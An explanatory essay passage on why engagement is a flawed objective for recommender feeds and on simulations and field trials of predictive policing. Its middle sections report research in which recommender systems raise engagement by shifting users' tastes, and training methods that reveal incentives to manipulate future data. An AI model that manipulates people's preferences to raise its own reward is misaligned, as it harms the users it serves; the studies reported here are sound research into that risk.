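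For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, choosing less than the top 49 percent of items can be counterproductive. Choosing only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows a user 10 posts out of 1,700 chooses the top 0.6 percent.

It is unclear which kind of error real feeds have. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot answers and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, but this is weak evidence about social media. The assumption that error is independent of value is also doubtful. If the posts that people most regret reading also provoke the most extreme reactions, strict selection will favour those posts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed such a case, in which expected value falls without limit even though the error averages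 zero at every level of value.

### Goodhart's law

These results are versions of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the selection effect "regressional" and describes three other ways for a proxy to fail. The examples from feeds are invented.

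- Causal: the proxy goes along with value but does not produce it. Good posts attract replies, but a platform that enlarges its reply button will get more replies to the same posts.
- Extremal: the relationship holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it. Someone who watches cookery videos for 20 minutes probably likes them, while someone who watches for nine hours may have a problem.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy. Once creators learn that replies count heavily, they end their posts with provocative questions.

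*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect is not Goodhart's law, because the relationship between score and value does not change. This seems right when errors are normally distributed. A score of 4 predicts a value of 2 however strictly the platform selects. The distinction matters in practice because a platform can reduce the regressional effect by finding a proxy more closely tied to value, whereas creators will start gaming any new proxy as soon as they discover it.

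### Objectives that leave things out

In the selection model, the error does not reduce value. Often, though, a feed has to give up one good thing to get more of another, because users' time and screen space are limited. A discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* distinguishes this trade-off argument, which it credits partly to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), from the argument about independent errors.

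Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that people care about L attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the system from increasing all of them forever. One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

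The table shows one possible path for a feed that initially does well on diversity and well-being. The starting values are invented, and no attribute can go below zero.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum the system maximises | Sum people value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

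At first both sums rise, as everyone hoped. After the second row, only the system's own sum rises. A team that stopped checking after the early gains would have good reason to think the objective was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase something in its objective. This alone need not be a disaster. In the table, people end up with 14.14, less than they started with but not terrible.

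Their main theorem says when the loss can be as large as one likes. It has two conditions:

- For every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective far enough pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designers included. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. It fails if, for example, gaining one point of revenue always lowers well-being by one point and the gain exactly offsets the loss in utility.

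For real feeds, the weakest assumptions are that the objective never changes and that optimisation runs to its limit. Companies change their objectives often, as X did when it cut the weight of a reply in August 2026. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can help, because small steps improve people's lives if the objective contains the attributes they currently care about most and the system wastes no resources. Someone then has to stop the optimisation, check what people now lack and write a new objective. If engagement alone guided the revisions, nobody would be checking the attributes that the objective omits.

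Another remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything outside its objective, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. But designers would need a way to hold community well-being constant, and they left it out of the objective because they could not measure it well. Research on advanced AI faces the same difficulty, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates it to the economics of paying an employee for results that only partly reflect good work.

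### When people choose what they don't want

An economist might reject the premise of the three-post example. If users open the quarrel and skip the tax guide, perhaps they prefer the quarrel and answered the survey the way they thought they should. This argument relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host has to decide whether to refill it, but cannot tell from the number of chips eaten whether the guest loves chips or hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach.

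Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive side responds only to the item on the screen. A reflective side thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. The platform in their model has good intentions and wants only to make users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
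- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user wants to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive side keeps responding. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

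expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the reflective side stays away from the platform and both quantities are zero.

The next table sets v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
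| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same engagement, but welfare is nine times as high in the second. A platform that counts items would record both changes as equally successful. The last row resembles the familiar case of a heavy social media user who suddenly deletes their account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how tempting its content is, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero welfare.

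More tempting content can leave users better off if it is also more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises from 2 to 2 + p as the content becomes more tempting, with q still at 0.8. Welfare then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and the user views about 6 items. If the platform keeps making content more tempting until engagement peaks, the user views about 14.5 items and welfare falls to zero. Higher engagement therefore accompanies higher welfare up to about 6 items, and lower welfare beyond that.

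The model shows that behaviour during a visit can't reveal whether a user is divided in this way, since two very different users can leave the same record. It doesn't prove that real users are divided. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit and can accurately predict how a visit will go, so nobody visits a platform that makes them worse off than staying away. A bad objective can destroy nearly all of the benefit of visiting, but the model would need another assumption for it to leave users worse off than if they had stayed away. Users might misjudge how long they will stay, or a habit might change what they enjoy later, as happens with addictive drugs. The model leaves out both possibilities, along with any effect on people other than the user.

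Always favouring people's reflective preferences over their behaviour also raises a philosophical problem. Someone may say in a survey that they want documentaries, watch comedy every evening and be better off for it. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that some appeals to impulse do users no harm. They suggest that platforms combine behavioural data with even a small amount of other data to identify which type of content they are showing.

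### Changing the user

So far we have assumed that the user's tastes are fixed. But a recommender can also raise engagement by changing them, if some tastes are easier to satisfy or predict than others.

A user who likes sport and politics equally might click on half the posts in a mixed feed. If the feed shows only politics, the user clicks on 40 percent of the first ten posts, comes to care more about politics, and clicks on 80 percent from then on. Over ten posts, the mixed feed gets 5 clicks and the political feed gets 4. Over 100 posts, the mixed feed gets 50 and the political feed gets 76. The political feed has the higher total from the fourteenth post on. Training that gives credit only for the next click will favour the mixed feed, while training that counts clicks over a long enough period will favour the political feed, which gets more clicks by changing the user's interests.

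*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour, as in the police and lending examples. A recommendation system can cause such a shift by changing users' interests, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, which raises average accuracy without improving any of the predictions. These shifts can also be good, as when an epidemic forecast prompts measures that work.

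Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that training reveals. In the sport and politics example, an incentive to change the user is always present, because changing the user would raise total clicks. Training on the next click alone normally hides this incentive, because the system never gets credit for later clicks. Surprisingly, they found that a seemingly harmless change in training can easily reveal it.

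The change they tested most was population-based training, in which engineers train many copies of a system at once. At intervals, a program replaces the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best. Each copy still has the same objective and learns only from immediate results. But the process now rewards long-term influence, because a copy that happens to make its future data easier will score well at the next comparison, and the program will duplicate it.

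Krueger and colleagues tested this with a tiny prediction problem containing two questions, where the most accurate answer to each was always zero. A wrong answer to one question made the other easier to predict on the next round. Systems given ordinary training settled on the accurate answers, but those given population-based training with a large population often gave wrong answers that made later questions easier.

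Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and where readers came back more often if they liked the top article. Adding population-based training with 20 copies made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also shifted readers' interests further and changed the mix of readers faster. Typically only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Some shift was inevitable because they wrote it into the simulation, so the informative result is the extra shift from population-based training. Rotating the copies among different groups of users, so that no copy benefited from its own influence, largely fixed the small prediction problem but did not work on the news site.

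In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied systems that explicitly pursue long-term engagement. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the most total reward, and compared it with a myopic recommender, which considers only the immediate response. They tested both on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever those users expected the feed to offer.

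Carroll and colleagues scored each system's recommendations in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

| System | Engagement (current tastes) | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

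The long-term system had the highest engagement, but users got almost nothing from it when judged by their original tastes. The myopic system also changed users' tastes, though less. In the third row, training gave equal weight to all three scores, so the system scored lower for recommendations that suited only the tastes it had created. This protected users' original tastes well but reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the unrestricted long-term system, a large enough loss for a company to notice.

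Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they caution that real users are more complicated. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Their benchmark, a random feed, is also debatable. It is a strange model of natural life, and penalising every departure from it would discourage a feed from introducing someone to a new interest that they come to love.

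Training can favour changing users' tastes only if recommendations affect those tastes, some part of the process rewards the later engagement, and the system has enough data and flexibility to find a strategy that works. X's ranking formula gives no direct credit for what the user will like next month. However, if engineers test versions of a feed on live users and keep whichever has the highest engagement after several weeks, their choices could have the same effect as population-based training. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their reasoning.

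El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a simple example of how ordinary testing can miss such effects. Their simulated user's tastes move towards the average of what the feed has shown. The test used to choose an algorithm assumed that the user's own taste counted as much as 50 past recommendations, when it counted as much as 5. Across 100,000 candidate settings, test scores and true results had a correlation of 0.8, which most engineers would consider good. Yet the setting with the best test score, 61,099, had a true result of 986, while the best true result available was 56,539. They say the example is too simple to be strong evidence about real platforms.

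### Flawed for whom?

Whether engagement is a flawed objective depends on what someone wanted from it, and a company that sells advertising may be getting exactly what it wants. The vast majority of social media revenue comes from advertising, according to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, and people who spend more time on a platform see more advertisements. Engagement may therefore be a fairly accurate proxy for the company's profit, in which case the flaw is in what the objective does to users or to the public.

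The interests of companies and users partly overlap, because a company earns nothing from users who leave. In the example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the company loses the user if it makes its content too tempting. Its best policy is to stop just short of that point, where the user views nearly 10 items per visit and gets almost no benefit from them. The risk of losing users therefore prevents the worst feed but does not lead to a good one. Competition might do more, since a better rival would raise W, the value of the user's time elsewhere, but it would help less if all the rivals maximised engagement too.

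The remedy depends partly on whether a company is mistaken or pursuing its own interest. The well-meaning platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would act differently if it had a better measure of welfare, but a company that profits from the difference between engagement and welfare could have the same measure and carry on as before. The ProMarket article describes a trade-off between engagement and welfare, based partly on an experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced daily time on Facebook by about 9 percent. It suggests that regulators monitor which metrics the algorithms optimise and how well those metrics match users' long-term welfare.

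Users and the public can also want different things. A feed that ranked posts by what people later called worthwhile would fix the problem in the three-post example, but it would not protect the subject of a false rumour that thousands of readers sincerely enjoyed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also applies to this feed, because user satisfaction is still an incomplete objective if people care about what happens to non-users too.

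## Simulations of police forecasting on city crime data

The urn proofs concern an imaginary city with one officer and two districts. To see how a forecast might behave in a real city, researchers simulate patrols using that city's crime records or survey figures. They also need a proxy for actual crime, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

### Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because drug use can be estimated from a health survey instead of police records. They built a simulated population that matched the city's demographics and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, varying mainly with population density. In the 2010 police records, however, two largely non-White, low-income areas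 had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have flagged. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the White rate. Estimated drug use was similar in all groups. According to a column from the American Mathematical Society, it was slightly higher among White residents, at just over 15 percent.

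That run had no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols found nothing new. In another run, Lum and Isaac added 20 percent to the crimes observed in every targeted square and fed the additions back into the algorithm. Its predictions for targeted squares increasingly exceeded those for other squares. The 20 percent was an assumption, though a fairly mild one, since it could never inflate a square's records by more than a fifth.

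PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Lum answered this and other criticisms in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). The records included incidents that led to no arrest, and about 65 percent of them concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra discoveries would distort the forecast even if the original records were perfect. This seems right, but the racial disparities do depend on the drug records, and the Oakland runs give no reason to expect the same ratios for burglary.

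Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data to test their urn model. They first paired the district with the most recorded drug incidents with the district that had the second most, and then with a randomly chosen district. They based the starting number of balls on past incidents and the true crime rates on estimated drug use. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a forecast that drops old records.

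| | Busiest district and runner-up | Busiest district and random district |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated true incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Busiest district's share of the records | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Its correct share of patrols | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Its final share, discovered crime only | 100% | 100% |
| Its final share, reports given equal weight | about 60% | about 66% |

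The last row comes from applying Ensign and colleagues' formula to these rates. They ran each simulation 1,000 times for 1,000 days. With their repair, which discards more of the records from whichever district gets more patrols, the urn moved to the correct shares in both pairings, with or without residents' reports. The repair worked even for the random district, which began with about 1 percent of the records and should have had 39 percent of the patrols.

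Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of records and sending the officer to each district in proportion to predicted crime. Across 300 one-year runs, the allocations fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle on the correct shares. With the repair, they stayed around the correct shares but were still quite noisy. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* attributes a simpler result to Ensign and colleagues, that hot spots grow hotter under PredPol whenever crime rates differ between areas. That happened in the urn, but the PredPol runs are clearer evidence of an unreliable forecast than of a steady shift towards one district.

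### Bogotá

If data on arrests and drug offences cause the problem, a company can avoid it by leaving those data out. PredPol said it did this, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said their crime data came from victims' reports. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims or witnesses report around 80 percent of the crimes that come to police attention, while officers on the scene report about 6 percent.

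*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested a forecast that used only victims' reports. It estimated actual crime from a 2014 survey by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia. The survey asked roughly 10,000 people whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others.

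In Usaquén, 18 percent of residents had been victims of crime and 13 percent of those had reported the crime, so the police would have known of roughly 2.3 victims per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13 percent had been victims and 28 percent of those had reported it, so the police would have known of roughly 3.6 per 100. Kennedy therefore looks more dangerous in police records, although a smaller share of its residents had been victims.

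Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey and deleted the unreported ones. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining crimes, then used it to choose 50 hot spots, each one square kilometre, on each of 189 days. They repeated the simulation 50 times. A model trained on all the crimes gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén 20.4 percent of the number it should have had, and Kennedy 126.1 percent. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot.

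Dividing each square's forecast by its district's reporting rate only partly corrected the forecasts. Most districts then had roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. The division raises every square in a district by the same factor, even though, by chance, some squares are missing more reports than others. Fixing this would take a separate survey for each of several hundred squares. Existing surveys also tend to record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes happened.

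Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no simple link between a district's wealth and the direction of the error. Their simulation is evidence that reported crime can send patrols to the wrong places, but not that these mistakes always harm the poor. The simulated patrols have no effect on crime or reporting, so there is no feedback loop, and the error comes entirely from victims not reporting crimes.

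### Is the model or the data to blame?

Akpinar and colleagues found much the same distortion when they replaced the earthquake-style model with a simple moving average of past crimes, which suggests that the data caused it. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) instead blame the model, arguing in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that an algorithm based on the theory of aftershocks will produce hot spots even where crime is random.

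One simulation scattered crimes at random over an artificial grid of 1,600 squares. Police recorded 30 percent of crimes by default and a larger share where the forecast was higher. The model learned from each day's records before making the next forecast. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although true crime was equally likely everywhere. A chance cluster of crimes was enough to attract patrols, which then recorded more crime there and so kept being sent back.

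The feedback loop did not always appear. The squares did not diverge when police recorded more crime by default and patrols added less to that amount. A run on more realistic data was inconclusive because each square had too few crimes. Chapman and colleagues call these data "Kent-like" but drew them from Hackney, in London.

Chapman and colleagues also ran PredPol with no police recording, and it correctly treated random crime as random. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, a 2026 study of Baltimore, Samin Semsar and colleagues object that this test changed the data but not the model, so the result is evidence against the claim that the model was at fault. This objection is sound. They also argue that the hot spots may simply reflect a shortage of officers, because police went only to the ten top-ranked areas. This objection is weaker,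 because Chapman and colleagues describe police attention as rising gradually with the forecast across the whole grid.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) cites the random-crime result under biases in data and attributes it to the fact that more police make crime easier to identify. That explanation fits the experiment better than the original one. But the loop requires both records that depend on patrols and a model that responds to recent records. If the forecast ignored the records, police would run the same patrols every day, whatever officers found. Which of the two a police force can change matters more than which is to blame, and Ensign and colleagues' repair needs only the records.

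### Baltimore

Police chose hot spots long before they had forecasting software, often from the same records, as Lum and Isaac acknowledge. A biased forecast might therefore still improve on what it replaces. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's published algorithm with traditional hot spot policing. They represented the traditional approach with kernel density estimation, which turns past crime locations into a smooth map of where crime is densest. One version used the past month of records, which is closer to normal police practice, and another used a year or more, to match the data they gave PredPol.

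They treated the crimes in Baltimore's police database as the true crimes. The simulation began on 1 January 2019, with the previous year's records as its history, and ran for 300 days. Each method assigned officers every morning, and only the crimes that officers detected or residents reported went into the records for the next day. An officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so with k officers the chance was

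1 − 0.5ᵏ

which gives 75 percent for two officers and 94 percent for four. Semsar and colleagues tried eight settings: 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or aggravated assaults only, and either no reports from residents or reports of 40 percent of crimes. They ran each setting 20 times.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did best on most measures. It had the highest accuracy (the share of crimes detected) in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police relative to crime, and in five it had the smallest gap in their average share of police. PredPol also spread police most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings, while the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

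The trends over time were less favourable to PredPol. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each gap grew during the simulation.

| Gap that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

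PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, though it started with a more even distribution of police, so its gaps had more room to grow. The exception was the racial gap in police share, which changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. Semsar and colleagues suggest that PredPol, which led over the 300 simulated days, might fall behind in a longer run, but they did not test this. They stopped at 300 days because real crime patterns shift over longer periods, which makes the effect of feedback hard to isolate.

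Some racial gaps shrank. In every such case, one group of neighbourhoods had more police at the start and policing was shifting towards the other. If that shift continued, the gap would close and then open in the opposite direction.

The direction of the trend depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used data on aggravated assaults, the trend was towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used data on all crimes, the trend was towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Most of the neighbourhoods it then most often over-policed, meaning that their share of the police exceeded their share of the crime, were also White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

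The apparent over-policing of White neighbourhoods is evidence that forecasts do not always lead to over-policing of Black neighbourhoods, as happened in Oakland. But the measure of over-policing relies on police records being complete. If officers had historically missed more crime in White neighbourhoods than in Black ones, some of the apparent over-policing of White neighbourhoods would be justified. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that the records are incomplete. They also gave every neighbourhood the same 40 percent reporting rate, so their simulation could not reproduce the distortion found in Bogotá.

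*Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) simulated Baltimore and Chicago with a different forecasting method, a neural network that learns to generate artificial crime data. It found a correlation of 0.83 between a neighbourhood's percentage of White residents and the likelihood of police detecting crime there. This is only partial confirmation, because the paper used the same kind of detection formula as the Baltimore study, and its results were most sensitive to the number of officers.

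### How strong the loop has to be

The runs on random crime show that a runaway loop can develop without prejudice or bias in the historical records. It develops if patrols follow the forecast and add substantially to the records, and the forecasting model is trained on those records with no adjustment for where officers went. The result depends critically on how much patrols add, which the researchers assumed in all these simulations. Lum and Isaac assumed a fifth more recorded crime in targeted squares. In the Baltimore study, a single officer detects half of all the crime in a neighbourhood, which seems far too high for offences like burglary.

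If officers on the scene account for 6 percent of a district's crime records, doubling the patrols might raise its total by about 6 percent, well short of the increase that Lum and Isaac assumed. For drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, doubling the patrols could come close to doubling the records. In 2017, P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a researcher affiliated with PredPol, tested how the model's settings changed when he added crimes to the records or deleted them. According to Semsar and colleagues, he found that deletions had to be substantial to shift the settings noticeably, while additions of 10 percent were enough. The test did not cover repeated rounds of patrols, in which small errors could build up.

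None of the simulations lets patrols deter crime, and all of those with patrols assume that officers go where the forecast sends them. In a real police force, deterrence and officers' own judgment could both weaken a feedback loop.

The simulations can't show how common runaway loops are in real police forces. With PredPol, the gap between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings, but the researchers chose those settings, so the same might not happen in every city. Estimating how common the loops are would require patrol logs from many forces, matched with records that separate crimes officers discovered from crimes residents reported.

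## Field trials of police forecasts

In field trials, researchers use a forecast to direct real patrols on randomly chosen days or in randomly chosen districts, then compare the results with those of other policing. Unlike the simulations, these trials need no assumptions about whether officers follow a forecast or deter crime. Most of them tested whether forecasts cut crime, so they provide only limited evidence about bias.

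### Los Angeles

The best-known trial, reported by Mohler, Short and colleagues in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. A crime analyst and PredPol's algorithm, which was adapted from earthquake models, separately drew maps with twenty boxes, each 500 by 500 feet. A random number generator then picked which map officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Commanders encouraged officers to spend any spare time in the boxes and let them choose their tactics. The researchers excluded days when the analyst was away, which left 510 days to compare.

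The algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts did. On days when officers used its map, its boxes contained 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles in the three divisions. On days when officers used the analysts' map, the analysts' boxes contained 2.2 percent.

It is less clear that the algorithm prevented more crime. Mohler and colleagues related each day's crime count to the time that officers spent in the boxes:

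crimes that day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is a division's expected daily crime with no patrols in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol. The estimate of β was −0.00098 for the algorithm's map, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes, and −0.00047 for the analysts' map. At average patrol levels, that is 7.4 percent less crime with the algorithm and 3.5 percent less with the analysts. Only the algorithm's effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is about 0.0005, with a standard error of about 0.0007, so the data are compatible with both maps working equally well.

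The formula also relies on patrol time, which was not randomised. On days with more crime, officers answer more emergency calls and have less time to patrol the boxes, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if patrols deterred no one. Comparing whole days avoids this problem, but the estimate is too imprecise to be much use. The Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. A true difference of 4 percent would be only about 14 crimes, which chance variation could easily hide.

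The paper discloses that two of its seven authors, Mohler and Brantingham, co-founded PredPol and that three more sat on its advisory board. The other two worked for the police forces involved. The paper reports standard errors, so outsiders can check how precise the comparison is, but people with a stake in the product still helped decide what to measure and which results to emphasise.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

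In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same trial to look for racial bias. They found no detectable difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the analyst's days and the algorithm's. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66 percent of the arrests they analysed on the analyst's days and 67 percent on the algorithm's. Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly either.

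Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests in the algorithm's boxes to the higher crime there, since arrests per crime were no higher. This is plausible because in Kent, England, where officers saw neither map, Mohler and colleagues found that the algorithm's boxes captured about one and a half times as much crime as the analyst's. However, if officers in a box recorded offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, dividing arrests by recorded crime would hide part of the effect of sending them there.

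The finding about ethnicity is also much weaker inside the boxes than across whole divisions. In Southwest's boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, and their share of all arrests rose from 70 to 76 percent, while arrests of White people stayed at 6. With so few arrests, the margin of error on the change in share is about 11 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a shift that matters to residents.

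Brantingham and colleagues report that the Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and that only 1.6 percent of these are arrests. They think the algorithm is unlikely to have increased stops and searches without also increasing arrests, but they lacked the data to rule this out. They also accept that their comparison cannot show whether arrests under both maps were biased. The analysts also worked from police crime records, so they might have shared any bias that the algorithm learned from those records.

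### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a forecast against conventional hot spot maps for 29 weeks in 2012. Three districts sent officers on overtime to 400-foot squares where a statistical model predicted property crime. Three matched districts targeted places where property crimes had recently clustered. RAND, a US research organisation, evaluated the trial in 2014 and found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups.

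That result is weak evidence against forecasting, because the trial covered only six districts and the police did not keep up the effort. Officers spent 1,149 hours on the programme in June and 351 in December. Two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, had 35 percent less property crime than their comparison districts over the first four months, but the difference then disappeared. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) also mentions the possibility that the forecasts added too little to ordinary hot spot maps to change policing. RAND had found that the predicted hot spots barely changed from month to month.

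Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, were more interested in what officers should do with a forecast. They had no financial stake in the software, HunchLab, which picked three 500-foot squares in each district for an eight-hour shift. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups:

- officers heard about the squares at roll call;
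- officers heard about them, and a marked car patrolled them;
- officers heard about them, and an unmarked car patrolled them;
- policing continued as usual, without the forecast.

The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015 and then, after a new random draw, violent crime for another three. In the districts that used marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31 percent lower than in the control districts. This estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The other two approaches did not noticeably reduce property crime, and none of the three clearly affected violent crime. Such small areas had little crime to prevent. Across all five control districts, the squares and the blocks around them had 68 property crimes in the first phase and 24 violent crimes in the second.

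*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports the clearest fall in crime, from a year-long trial in Pittsburgh that began in November 2017. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half and gave police the predicted hot spots in one half at a time, alternating weekly. They withheld the other hot spots as a comparison. Serious violent crime was 25.3 percent lower in the hot spots that police received, a difference of 24 crimes. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after each one.

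Sophisticated prediction may have contributed little to the 24-crime reduction. There were 19 fewer crimes at chronic hot spots, which the researchers identified with a simple 12-month average, and five fewer at temporary hot spots, which a neural network picked.

The style of policing may have mattered more. Pittsburgh's policy told officers on these patrols to engage with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. Foot patrols were associated with significant falls in violence, but car patrols were not. Officers chose whether to walk or drive, so this part of the comparison was not randomized. Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that their results depend critically on the community-oriented approach and that aggressive patrols in the same places could do substantial harm.

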